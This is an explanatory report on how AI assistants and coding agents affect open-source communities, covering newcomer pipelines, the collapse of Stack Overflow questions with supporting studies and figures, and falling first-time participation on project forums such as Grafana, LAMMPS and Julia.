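# How developers' use of AI assistants changes open-source communities

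## How open-source projects find, teach and keep contributors

Open-source projects are pieces of software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers and paid staff develop them, usually in public. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site that about 36 million developers joined in 2025, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026).

Each project is run by a small group of maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and look after the project as a whole. Contributors send in code, documentation or bug reports. Users outnumber both groups, and most never send anything. Maintainers get tired, change jobs and leave, and a volunteer project usually has no money to hire replacements, so it has to find them among its users. For decades, this process mostly began when a user got stuck and asked a question in public, which started a conversation.

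Many developers now ask an AI assistant those questions. An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to answer questions or suggest code on request. A growing share of the code that projects receive is also generated by AI. Both changes affect how users become contributors and, occasionally, maintainers.

### From a first question to a first accepted change

Ines, an invented newcomer, works for a river authority and uses a small open-source library that reads files from water gauges. When the library stops with an error, she searches the web, finds nothing, and posts a question on the project's forum with the error message and the first lines of the file. A regular user replies that the library expects the month before the day, and that one setting avoids the problem. They add that the error message is misleading and that somebody should report it.

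Ines opens an issue, which is a public report of a fault or a request to the project. Each issue has its own page where anyone can comment. A maintainer reproduces the fault, marks the issue as suitable for a beginner, and asks whether Ines would like to try fixing it.

Ines copies the code to her own account, changes six lines and saves them as a commit, a recorded change with a short description. Then she sends a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. Its page shows the old lines beside the new ones, and the project's automatic tests run on the result. During code review, the maintainer reads the change and comments on particular lines, saying that the fix works but breaks files with no date, and that it needs its own test. Ines revises the change twice before the maintainer accepts it, and it then goes out to everyone who uses the library.

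A maintainer could probably write a newcomer's code faster alone, and the extra time goes into teaching. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied Google Summer of Code, a program that has paired newcomers with mentors in more than 1,000 open-source organizations since 2005. It describes mentoring as continuing during review, when mentors see from the submitted code how much the newcomer has understood and the newcomer learns from their comments. Some former participants return as mentors, which is how the program renews itself. All of this assumes that code reveals something about the person who submitted it, which is less true when AI wrote the code.

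Von Krogh, Spaeth and Lakhani (2003) studied how people joined Freenet, a peer-to-peer file-sharing project, and introduced the term "joining script" for the steps a newcomer goes through before the existing developers let them in. *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024) reports an earlier finding that volunteers tended to start with an email and a bug report, went on to a bug fix, and eventually gained access to the project's repository (its store of code and past changes), usually after two to three years. Because of this delay, counts of maintainers from 2024 could hardly show a loss of newcomers to AI. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so someone who asked it a first question in early 2023 instead of asking the project would have been due for repository access only in 2025 or 2026.

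### Learning at the edge of a community

The usual theory behind this picture is legitimate peripheral participation, which the anthropologist Jean Lave and the computer scientist Etienne Wenger set out in *Situated Learning* (1991). In their account, people learn by taking part in a practice alongside those who already know it. They worked from ethnographic accounts of Liberian tailors, Mayan midwives, US Navy quartermasters, supermarket meat cutters and nondrinking alcoholics. *Many Destinations, Many Pathways* (2022) gives the example of a new midwife who begins by boiling water and cleaning scissors. These tasks are easy and low-risk but necessary for the birth, and the novice is in the room while the experienced midwives work.

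Each word in the term adds a condition. The participation is real work rather than an exercise. It is peripheral because a mistake there does little harm. It is legitimate because the community accepts the newcomer as having a reason to be there. Ines's six lines meet all three conditions, and her forum question arguably does too.

Newcomers to open-source projects seem to start by watching and gradually take on more. *A Methodological Framework for Socio-Cognitive Analyses of Collaborative Design* (2006) traced how individual developers joined the Python project's discussions and began contributing code. They first watched, learning the group's norms and how the experts worked. Later they had to write code in public, which the community examined before the core members accepted or rejected it. Some of their paths ended in rejection, so taking part in a small way did not guarantee a larger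 role.

In the extracts reprinted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger call their idea "an analytical viewpoint on learning" and deny that it is a teaching technique. It gives no estimate of how many future maintainers a project loses when one kind of edge task disappears, so that loss has to be counted.

Asking a question in a public forum gets the asker an answer and leaves a record that the next person with the same error can find through a search engine. It also makes the asker visible to people who might invite them to get more involved, as the regular user did by suggesting that somebody report the misleading message. Mara Averick, who leads contributor experience at stdlib, an open-source JavaScript library, argued in a 2026 post that such exchanges help a project notice newcomers and help newcomers discover that there are people behind the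 software.

If Ines had asked an AI assistant, she might well have had her workaround in seconds, while the forum could have taken days or never replied. Her problem would be solved, maybe better than before. But the next person with the same file would find no record of the answer, the maintainer would never hear that the error message is misleading, and nobody would invite Ines to fix anything. Averick argues that getting stuck used to bring in contributors, though no one had planned it that way. She also concedes that most users never wanted to become more involved, and that projects depend on the few who do. Her evidence is more than a hundred interviews with people around the project, plus conversations with peers, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how large its effect is.

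### AI assistants, coding agents and how many developers use them

A coding agent carries out a whole programming task with little step-by-step direction, whereas an AI assistant answers questions or makes suggestions and leaves the rest to the developer. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a language model running in a loop. The model gets a task and proposes an action, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests. The surrounding program carries out the action, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and feeds the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. Some agents then also write the commit and open the pull request.

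Assistants and agents affect open-source communities differently. An assistant can answer the question Ines would have asked on the forum, while an agent can do everything that would have followed, up to and including a pull request whose sender has never read the code.

Most developers now use AI assistants. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83 percent of respondents look for answers by searching online and 70 percent ask an AI. Among those who use AI, 66 percent work with coding agents and 63 percent with chatbots. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that between May and July 2026, 90 percent used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68 percent used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, though it reweighted its sample partly to correct for familiarity with its own products.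 Neither survey shows how much of this use is in open-source projects.

Researchers estimate how many projects use coding agents by looking for traces, since agents often leave configuration files in a project or sign commits as co-authors. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 recently active GitHub projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They found files that mention agents in 15,467 projects, and commits or pull requests signed by agents in another 12,951. Together these are 22.20 percent of the projects, which is the low estimate of agent use.

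The high estimate corrects for agent use that leaves no trace. Only 61.03 percent of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If agents go undetected equally often in other projects, the 12,951 projects correspond to about 21,220, and the total comes to 28.66 percent. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation.

In June 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, on projects created after late August 2025. They also remeasured the older sample.

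| Sample | When measured | Projects | Low estimate | High estimate | Adopters with over 20% AI-assisted commits* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older projects | February 2026 | 128,018 | 22.20% | 28.66% | 18.8% |
| Older projects, again | April 2026 | 127,670 | 26.46% | 32.89% | 21.1% |
| New projects | April 2026 | 12,794 | 71.83% | 76.15% | 41.2% |

*Among projects with visible agent files.

Adoption was more than twice as high in new projects as in older ones, where it rose about four percentage points in under two months. Part of the gap probably comes from the selection rules. A project that reaches 100 commits within a few months is more likely than most to have an agent writing them, as the follow-up acknowledges. New projects also have fewer contributors, and one individual created more agent-marked repositories in the period than Microsoft did. Some of that 72 percent must be projects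 that one person is building with agents, with no community for AI to change.

Studies may undercount agents' commits by more than they overcount them. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several kinds of trace that agents leave across more than 180 million repositories. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in their October 2025 data. Searching for the agent's account name, the method most adoption studies rely on, would have found only 3.3 percent of them. Robbes and colleagues also combine several signals, but developers can switch the signatures off, and the researchers suspect that many supposedly human commits in new projects are an agent's work.

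*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 agent-written pull requests from 2,361 projects and found that only a small subset of the projects used agents heavily. In larger projects, only a small fraction of contributors took part in agent-written pull requests.

### How to separate an effect from a trend

If a forum gets fewer questions after an AI assistant appears, the assistant may be the cause, or the forum may already have been shrinking. Difference-in-differences, a method for telling these explanations apart, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

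Say forum A's users can reach a new assistant and forum B's cannot. The numbers are invented.

| Questions per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A (assistant available) | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Forum B (assistant unavailable) | 400 | 360 | −10% |

Forum B, which had no assistant, fell 10 percent, from 400 questions a week to 360. Had forum A followed the same trend, it would have fallen from 1,000 to 900. It fell to 700, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 200 fewer questions a week, or 22 percent below the expected level. In a before-and-after comparison of forum A alone, the estimate would be the full drop of 300. Using raw counts instead of percentages gives (700 − 1,000) − (360 − 400) = −260. Percentages make more sense for forums of such different sizes, but the choice can change the result.

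The method needs a comparison group that would otherwise have changed in parallel. Researchers can't observe what would have happened to forum A, so they check whether the two forums followed similar trends in the years before. That check can miss a one-off event, such as forum A tightening its posting rules in the same month.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the assistant. If some of forum B's users use the assistant through a foreign connection, activity on B falls too and the estimated effect is too small. If people leave forum A and start posting on B, activity on B rises and the estimated effect is too large.

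Forums offer a fairly clean test of ChatGPT's effect because governments and companies decided where it was available. Open-source projects choose for themselves whether to use agents, and those that do were different to begin with. In the February data from Robbes and colleagues, 26.37 percent of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files, against 7.96 percent of the oldest tenth. A young project that adopts an agent might have grown quickly without it. When agent use goes undetected, agent users are also counted in the comparison group, which usually pulls the estimated effect toward zero. With adoption above 70 percent among new projects, comparison groups that don't use agents are getting hard to find.

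### Collaboration, knowledge sharing and retention

Whether AI has weakened open-source communities is too vague a question to test. Researchers can instead count three things, each of which could change without the others.

Collaboration is people working on each other's code and problems. Useful measures of it include the number of people who discuss a pull request and how often contributors review one another's work. Total activity is a poor substitute for these measures. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that pushes (uploads of commits) and pull requests from developers in one economy to public projects in another grew by 16 percent in one quarter. The same developers could produce that rise by using agents to send more code, without communicating with each other at all.

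Knowledge sharing means posting questions, answers and explanations where strangers can find them. The simplest measure is the number of posts, but a forum loses much less when people stop repeating old questions than when they stop asking new ones.

Retention means that people who join a project or forum keep taking part. Measuring it requires a starting group, a waiting period and a minimum level of activity, for example the share of January's first-time contributors who contribute again within six months. The rate alone can mislead because it can rise while the number of people who stay falls. If 100 newcomers arrive one year and 12 stay, retention is 12 percent. If 40 arrive the next year and 8 stay, retention rises to 20 percent, but the project has gained a third fewer potential maintainers.

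## Programming questions move from public forums to private AI chats

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is a long and unusually complete public record of how developers share knowledge. The bloggers Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened it in 2008, when programmers who searched for an error message often landed on Experts Exchange, a site that charged about $20 a month for answers other programmers had written unpaid. Stack Overflow was free to read. It now holds 24.14 million questions, according to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a former contributor's essay. Many of them concern open-source libraries, and for a small project with no forum of its own, Stack Overflow was often the only public place to get help.

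### What happens to a question

If Ines, the newcomer from the river authority, had posted her error on Stack Overflow, she would have tagged it with the language and the library. Anyone could have answered. Readers vote on answers and the site ranks them by votes, so a good late answer can overtake a poor early one. Someone on a newer version of the library might have commented that the fix no longer works there. If an older question covered the same problem, users could have closed hers as a duplicate and linked to the older one. Anything not deleted would have stayed on a public page that search engines can find, under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse the text with credit.

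An AI assistant writes its answer from patterns in its training data, sometimes after searching the web or reading the library's code. Ines is the only person who checks the answer, usually by running it. If the fix works on her file but breaks files with no date, nobody else is there to notice. The conversation stays in her account and on the servers of the AI company, which may be able to learn from it. Anyone else with the same error has to ask again and may get a different answer.

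A coding agent can remove the need to ask a question. It runs the program, hits an error and works around it, and the developer may never learn that the library's error message is misleading. *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, argues that developers who use assistants built into code editors also no longer stop to ask anyone.

### The first six months after ChatGPT

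*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 was less likely to affect. The Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site, serve programmers in countries where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow take university-level and research-level mathematics questions. The free version of ChatGPT at the time was bad at these, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

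The team counted posts, meaning questions and answers together, for 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks after it. They then fitted this model:

log(posts on a site in a week) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0) + error

The site effect accounts for permanent differences in size between sites, and the week effect accounts for anything that affects all five sites at once, such as a holiday. β is then Stack Overflow's extra change after the release. The estimate is −0.163. Because the model uses logarithms, this is a fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15 percent.

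That 15 percent is an average over the whole period, including the first weeks, when few people used ChatGPT. A second version of the model estimates a separate effect for each week. The estimated fall gradually grows and levels off at about 25 percent by the end of April 2023, which is the headline figure. The team's earlier preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), put the fall at 16 percent. That figure is also an average, so it is comparable to the later paper's 15 percent, and the two agree closely.

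In raw numbers, weekly posts went from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. Between 2016 and 2022 the site had been losing roughly 7,000 weekly posts a year, so ChatGPT's first half-year brought nearly three years' worth of the earlier decline. (The paper says more than five years' worth, which its own figures don't support.)

The team calls 25 percent a lower bound because ChatGPT probably cut posting on the comparison sites too, which would make the estimate too small. People in Russia and China can reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, and VPN use jumped when Italy blocked ChatGPT. Posting also kept falling after the study's data ended, to about 30,000 a week by May 2024. The team chose not to extend its analysis to that period because Russian and Chinese users had capable models by then and newer models had become much better at mathematics, so the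 comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

The estimate is a lower bound only with respect to that one kind of error. Anything else that hurt Stack Overflow alone in the same months would make the estimate too large. The result held up in several checks: adding site-specific trends, starting the data in 2019, and dropping the Russian and Chinese sites. It is weaker for questions alone, where the estimated fall is 10 percent and statistically marginal (p < 0.1), so answers must have fallen by more than 15 percent.

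Stronger evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline comes from comparing programming languages. Across 69 languages and related tags, posts tended to fall more for those with more GitHub projects, such as Python and JavaScript (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT should handle these languages best because they have the most public code to train on. A general loss of interest in Stack Overflow would not obviously produce this pattern.

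The team also split posts by how many times the author had posted before. This comparison excludes Segmentfault because its data lack that information.

| Author's earlier posts | Posts per week before ChatGPT | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 8% |
| 1–10 | almost 20,000 | 22% |
| 11–100 | about 17,500 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 16,000 | 15% |

Posting fell least among first-time posters, which is surprising if one expects beginners to switch to ChatGPT first. That finding may be wrong. Burtch and colleagues, whose study del Rio-Chanona's team discusses, used a different comparison and found a fall of about 20 percent within 15 weeks, with a sharp drop among new users. The disagreement is unresolved, and it matters for open source, which depends on people taking part in public for the first time. Users with more than ten posts cut their answers more than their questions. Del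 Rio-Chanona's team suggests this is because fewer readers meant less recognition for answering.

Post quality, as measured by votes, didn't change. The team scored each post by its upvotes minus downvotes after five weeks. The share of bad questions stayed flat, though it should have shrunk if ChatGPT had mostly taken over those questions. Votes are a crude measure, and the team accepts that the remaining questions might have become harder without attracting more votes.

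### The count from 2023 to late 2026

Anyone can query the database of the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, through a tool called the Data Explorer, but the question counts people publish from it conflict. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1,442, the former contributor's essay reports 1,346, and Huxiu reports 1,304.

Deletions probably explain most of the difference between the three counts. All three include only questions that still exist, and moderators and askers keep deleting questions, so a month's total falls each time someone recounts it. PPC Land's figure comes from a chart published on August 7, and Huxiu's article appeared on August 15. The total for December 2025 also fell, from 3,862 questions in a count from early January to 3,314 by August.

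Two lower figures are less reliable. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the count at about 300 a month at the start of the year, but the site received 2,910 questions in January, or 94 a day, so it would have received 300 in about the first three days. On October 29, 2026, *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog, reported that the count had fallen below 1,000 a month and repeated a commenter's claim that it had been that low for a year. The commenter was wrong, because the lowest full month in the Data Explorer up to July was June 2026, with 1,076 questions. The count may since have fallen below 1,000, or the last point on the chart may cover only part of October. From May to July, the site received between 1,000 and 1,500 questions a month, less than 1 percent of its peak.

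The yearly totals, which PPC Land took from the same database, matter more than any of these disputes.

| Year | Questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −14% in two years |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 | −6% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% in two years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

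The number of questions has fallen faster each year since ChatGPT's release. Huxiu calculates that users posted roughly as many questions in the first seven months of 2026 as in two days in 2016.

### An older decline, strict moderation and chat apps

Stack Overflow began shrinking at least four years before ChatGPT launched, and some of the later loss would have happened without it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and the monthly number of questions did peak in March of that year, at 207,204. But yearly totals stayed above two million from 2013 through 2017, which suggests a later start.

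A rough projection suggests that the earlier decline explains only part of the drop in questions. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of new questions on the site fell by about 15 percent a year. At that pace, the site would have received around 820,000 questions in 2025, but it received 109,000. The projection is probably too low, because 2020 was a pandemic high and starting from it overstates the earlier decline.

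Unfriendly moderation is the usual explanation for the earlier decline. Atwood and Spolsky wanted each question to stay useful for ten years, like an encyclopedia entry, which gave moderators a reason to close duplicates and vague questions. Around 2014, moderators began closing them faster. A newcomer's question could be closed within minutes, with a link to an eight-year-old thread that might not fit. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which were closed, ignored or given unexplained negative scores. In 2018 Jay Hanlon, then a vice president at Stack Overflow, wrote that "too many people experience Stack Overflow as a hostile or elitist place."

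Moderation explains why people wanted to leave better than it explains when they left, because the strict rules were already years old in 2022, when the site still received 1.3 million questions. AI assistants, which never close a question, gave unhappy users an alternative, so the two causes probably worked together. Hermes also relays online commenters' observation that the other Stack Exchange sites show the same decline despite moderating differently. If so, moderation can't be the main cause, though comments on a news site are weak evidence.

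Many projects now answer questions on the chat services Discord and Slack. Both were popular long before 2022, so a move to these services fits the slow decline of 2018 to 2022 much better than the collapse afterward. Most channels are closed to search engines, so the questions asked there are hard to count and, like questions asked in ChatGPT, mostly lost to the next person searching for them.

In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg argues that AI alone can't explain the fall in questions after 2022, because in 2023 volunteer moderators went on strike and the company changed its rules on AI content. That's a fair caution for the later years, but it doesn't affect the 25 percent estimate, whose data stop at the end of May 2023, before the strike began in June. There is no comparable estimate for the period when most of the remaining questions disappeared. The case that AI caused most of that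 loss rests on the timing, developers' survey responses, and the lack of any other explanation that is big enough.

### Volunteers and experts who stopped contributing

A community can also lose volunteers because of how its owner responds to AI, as the 2023 Stack Overflow moderator strike shows. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had effectively banned posts written with it. On May 29, 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop flagging AI-generated content. The moderators said that this made their job impossible and that nobody had consulted them, and they stopped work until early August.

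*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani, TeBlunthuis and Li, 2025) examines the strike through interviews with 14 people and 2,070 messages on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the sites are run. According to the former contributor's essay, the paper concludes that the strike grew out of years of declining governance. The company had gone from discussing decisions with volunteers to announcing them, and the AI policy was only the last thing to go wrong. In an earlier dispute, in September 2019, the company removed Monica Cellio as a moderator after she questioned a code of conduct it hadn't yet published. Twenty of the roughly 600 moderators protested publicly. An open-source project whose leaders impose an AI policy on unpaid reviewers could face a similar conflict, whether the policy allows AI or restricts it.

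Experts seem to be leaving too. In *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, Amir (2026) reports for TechRadar on research that found AI is pushing expert contributors off Stack Overflow. The article includes the line "quality decays exponentially following AI arrival." Huxiu also describes highly rated contributors leaving at an increasing rate, and suggests that AI-generated text makes it harder for readers to recognize the effort behind an expert's answer, so experts have less reason to write one.

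This seems to conflict with the flat vote scores in the 2024 study. The simplest explanation is that quality may have held up for the first six months and fallen later. Authors with more than 100 posts were already posting about 15 percent less in those six months. A press report is weak support for the word "exponentially," but a decline is plausible and would reinforce itself, because when experts stop answering, public questions get slower and worse replies, which gives people another reason to use an assistant.

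### Did only the simple questions leave?

Stack Overflow has responded to the collapse by saying that people still bring it their hard questions. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reprints most of an October 2026 post by the company's senior vice president of community, who cites the 2026 survey, in which 64 percent of respondents visit less for simple questions. The vice president adds that developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to verify AI answers. If this fully explains the collapse, the public record has lost little of value.

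The counts make it unlikely that only simple questions left the site. It received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 1,442 in July 2026. Even if every question in July 2026 was advanced, nearly 99 percent of the 2022 questions would have to have been simple for the number of advanced questions to have held steady. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found little sign early on that simple questions were leaving while advanced ones stayed. They cite an estimate that duplicates make up only 3 percent of posts, and they found that experienced users cut back about as much as inexperienced ones.

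AI assistants now answer questions that ChatGPT could not in 2023, so a question that is hard for a person can be easy for AI. If the assistant answers a question correctly for everyone who asks, the people asking lose little without a public page. The loss matters when the assistant is wrong and no other reader is there to correct it. It also affects maintainers, who no longer see which parts of their software confuse people.

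Developers say they want people involved when they doubt an AI answer. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey asked why they would still ask another person in a future where AI can do most coding tasks. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the top reason, chosen by 75 percent, was not trusting the AI's answers. Because the question was hypothetical, this shows what people expect to do. In the 2026 survey, which comes closer to measuring behavior, 72 percent named the people they work with as a place to look for specific answers, ahead of the code (63 percent) and the documentation (60 percent). An early 2026 poll, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), found that only 1 percent of respondents learn with AI alone and that half combine it with Stack Overflow.

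Asking colleagues or using Stack Overflow alongside AI does not bring the public questions back. Asking a colleague leaves no more of a public record than asking an assistant, and a volunteer maintaining a library at night may have no colleagues to ask. Half of respondents can use Stack Overflow alongside AI while hardly anyone posts there, because most visitors only read. Hermes also cites the 2026 survey's findings that 29 percent ask fewer questions and 27 percent contribute less.

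Stack Overflow ran all of these surveys. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the company promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users are more likely to see it. People who switched to AI and never came back are the least likely to answer, so the survey probably understates how many left. Findings that developers want verified human answers also help the company sell its archive to AI developers and sell businesses a product for managing their own knowledge.

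The survey questions also change from year to year. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents have some trust in AI output, up from 31 percent the year before. But the 87 percent includes 48 percent of respondents who trust the output when they can easily verify it. Most of the others in that group trust it only for low-risk work or exclude important decisions. Only 7 percent of respondents trust AI with many tasks, including important decisions. Trust has probably risen, but by less than the two totals suggest.

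### The worry about training data

Much of language models' ability to fix programs comes from training on public posts, and Stack Overflow was an important source. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that as people stop posting because the models answer well, the next models have fewer new human posts to learn from. From their reading of the research, they consider text written by models a poor replacement, because models trained on other models' output can lose quality, like a photocopy of a photocopy.

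Their second concern is competition. When a developer tells ChatGPT that its fix didn't work, OpenAI may learn something that its rivals don't. Troubleshooting knowledge that used to be public then belongs to whichever company has the most users, and the open data that a new competitor could start from stops growing.

The first argument assumes that models need a steady supply of new human questions and answers, which now looks doubtful. Models can also learn from documentation, source code and project issues. Their developers can train them on programming tasks where tests, rather than human answers, show whether the code works. AI companies also hold enormous numbers of private conversations. Models have become far better at programming since 2023, although new public questions have almost stopped, so the general prediction has not come true so far.

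A narrower version of the argument still holds. When a new release of a library fails in a way its documentation doesn't mention, the users who hit the failure are the first to know. They used to write about it publicly. Now an assistant may find the cause by reading the code, or the company behind it may learn from many users' complaints, but rival models, open models and human readers have less information. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found smaller losses for less popular languages in 2023, which they took as a modest reason for optimism because models most need data on those languages. With 1,442 questions a month left across all languages, that optimism is probably no longer justified.

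Stack Overflow is trying to rebuild the public record with the help of coding agents. In June 2026 it announced Stack Overflow for Agents, a site where agents post what they have learned and check one another's solutions. Developers link their agents to their own accounts, so each agent's reputation is tied to a person. If the site works, other agents, and perhaps maintainers, could find answers that would otherwise have stayed in private sessions. The posts would still be machine-written, so their value as training data would depend on how well the agents, or the people behind them, check that the solutions work.

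## Project chat channels and forums see fewer first-time visitors

Stack Overflow covers programming as a whole, so a newcomer's question there may never reach anyone who works on the software. Many projects also run their own mailing lists, Slack or Discord chats, or Discourse forums. Maintainers and experienced users read these, so they are better places to recruit contributors. They are also harder to study, because few projects publish a full history of the activity there.

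### Grafana's missing newcomers

The most specific account of a project losing newcomers is about Grafana, open-source software that turns monitoring data into charts and dashboards. David Allen and Amanda Wagner work with its users for Grafana Labs, which develops it. They described the loss in *The AI Shockwave in Open Source Communities*, a talk at FOSDEM 2026, a free-software conference in Brussels.

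Allen had come to expect the community to grow by 8 to 18 percent a quarter, almost regardless of what the company did. Then the number of people joining fell by 27 percent in one quarter. The team suspected a measurement error but concluded that the drop was real. Grafana's website team and people at other companies reported that organic traffic (visitors from unpaid search results) was down by about 30 percent. Allen attributed much of this to people taking their questions to ChatGPT and similar assistants.

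Allen doesn't specify whether the usual growth of 8 to 18 percent was in total membership or in the number of people joining, so it is unclear how bad the quarter was. Suppose 1,000 people joined in the previous quarter and 730 in the bad one. If the usual growth was in total membership, a community of 10,000 still grew by about 7 percent. If it was in the number of people joining, Allen would have expected 1,080 to 1,180 people to join, and the shortfall was 32 to 38 percent.

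The evidence covers one quarter at one company, with no comparison group. The speakers didn't say which quarter it was or whether the numbers recovered. The traffic losses elsewhere suggest a common cause.

An audience member who had used Grafana for years suggested that the company's own product changes were to blame, since it had dropped some older products and the newer ones were hard to switch to. Allen had no breakdown of why people leave, because those who have left don't answer surveys. But the 27 percent refers to people who never joined, so data on leavers would do little to explain it. Product changes could also put newcomers off, although Grafana still seems to be growing. Mara Averick, whose post for stdlib retells the talk, adds that its user numbers were still rising. Grafana Labs (2026) announced in August that it had passed 10,000 customers, though paying customers are not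 the same people as forum newcomers.

Some of the AI that people asked instead of the community was Grafana's own. In the year before the talk, Allen had set up "Ask AI" areas in the project's Slack and forum, where people know they are asking a program, and the website offers the same service. Allen and Wagner wondered whether they had partly caused the decline themselves. Answers in the Slack and forum areas at least stay visible to other members, who can also see whether the asker found them useful. The company also sells an AI agent that helps users troubleshoot their monitoring data, and more than 18,000 organizations now use it.

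### Four phases and an aging population

Wagner and Allen divide membership into four phases, numbered from zero:

| Phase | What people do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Make first contact, often by asking a basic question in public |
| 1 | Make a first contribution, such as writing something for the community |
| 2 | Take part regularly and feel at home |
| 3 | Lead, maintain or champion the project (about 1 percent of members) |

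People in phase 3 also help those in the earlier phases. A question on Grafana's forum used to have a good chance of getting a reply from one of the project's official champions. The speakers argue that AI competes mostly with phases 0 and 1 and that the veterans have stayed, but they gave no figure for the veterans.

Allen compared the result to a fall in a country's birth rate. Little seems wrong for some years because the adults are still working, but fewer people are growing up to replace them. Allen thought Grafana could probably ignore the problem for a couple of quarters. Even a well-run welcome program can't replace departing maintainers if fewer newcomers arrive.

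LAMMPS is a widely used open-source program that simulates materials atom by atom. In *How can we encourage (more) people to use the forum?*, a discussion on its forum, a developer notes that the three most senior developers have retired or soon will. The developer also complains that extremely few people answer questions, because everyone seems to wait for somebody more senior.

A shortage of easy questions could make this worse. Forum managers in *Anyone else seeing a drastic drop in community activity?* suspect that newer members learn to help by answering simple questions, and that AI now answers those instead. In *AI Ate the Homework*, BekahHW, an organizer of the online developer community Virtual Coffee, reports fewer new helpers in several communities, though neither source gives counts.

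### When newcomers and projects can't see each other

Averick's argument is about more than lost questions. Averick draws on Charles Vogl's book *The Art of Community*, which describes people moving through rings from visitor to member to elder. Someone further in has to invite them, so each side must know the other exists. Ines, the newcomer from the river authority, might use her library through an AI assistant for years and think of the library only as a component her program needs.

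Forums have always had lurkers, who read without posting. Averick argues that lurkers were still present in the community. They saw how people treated beginners, learned who knew what, and could speak up after a year of silence. Someone who gets every answer from an assistant may never open the forum.

If that is right, reading should fall along with posting. This seems to have happened at Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling devices around the house. In *Forum stats*, a thread on the project's forum, a participant with access to the forum's figures reports that page views by logged-in users fell 63 percent, though the number of accounts held steady and the software kept gaining users. Total traffic rose 33 percent over the same period, presumably because of anonymous visitors. On the forum for Julia, a programming language for scientific computing, page views nearly doubled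 while posts fell sharply, and members suspect that the extra views came from programs collecting text for AI companies. Total page views are therefore a poor measure of human readers.

Users and maintainers of CKAN, an open-source system for publishing public data, discussed Averick's argument in *Is AI changing engagement across the CKAN ecosystem?* Most recognized it from their own habits, but nobody provided counts for CKAN. One participant pointed out that the project holds two open meetings a week that few people know about. So some of the invisibility comes from poor publicity, which would be a problem without AI too.

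### Counts from other projects

Figures or rough trends are available from three projects' forums. The LAMMPS numbers come from a developer's post in *What other sources of information do you use for help* (2025), and the Julia ones from *Announcement frequency on Discourse over time*.

| Forum | Period | Change in posting |
|---|---|---|
| LAMMPS | Mid-2024 to August 2025 | Posts from about 900 to 450 a month, new topics from about 200 to 85 |
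| Home Assistant | Since about April 2025 | Well down, no figure given |
| Julia | Not stated, reported in 2026 | Posts and users both down by about two thirds |

The LAMMPS figures are the most useful because they give monthly numbers and compare the same season in two years, so summer holidays and teaching terms don't explain the drop. The number of first-time posters also fell. The developer who collected the figures noticed this because moderators have to approve a newcomer's first post to keep out spam.

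That developer didn't believe AI was the cause, because they had seen too many incorrect LAMMPS scripts written by AI. Other forum members suggested that the documentation had improved, but that happened over more than five years, which doesn't fit a drop concentrated in three months. They also pointed to cuts in US research funding, but posting seemed to fall in every region. In the later thread, several participants brought up AI again. A doctoral student in South Korea wrote that assistants could now produce working scripts for simple simulations, and that beginners prefer an instant answer that is good enough to one that takes days. Even if many AI answers are wrong, as the developer objected, people may stop asking in public if the answers seem correct to them.

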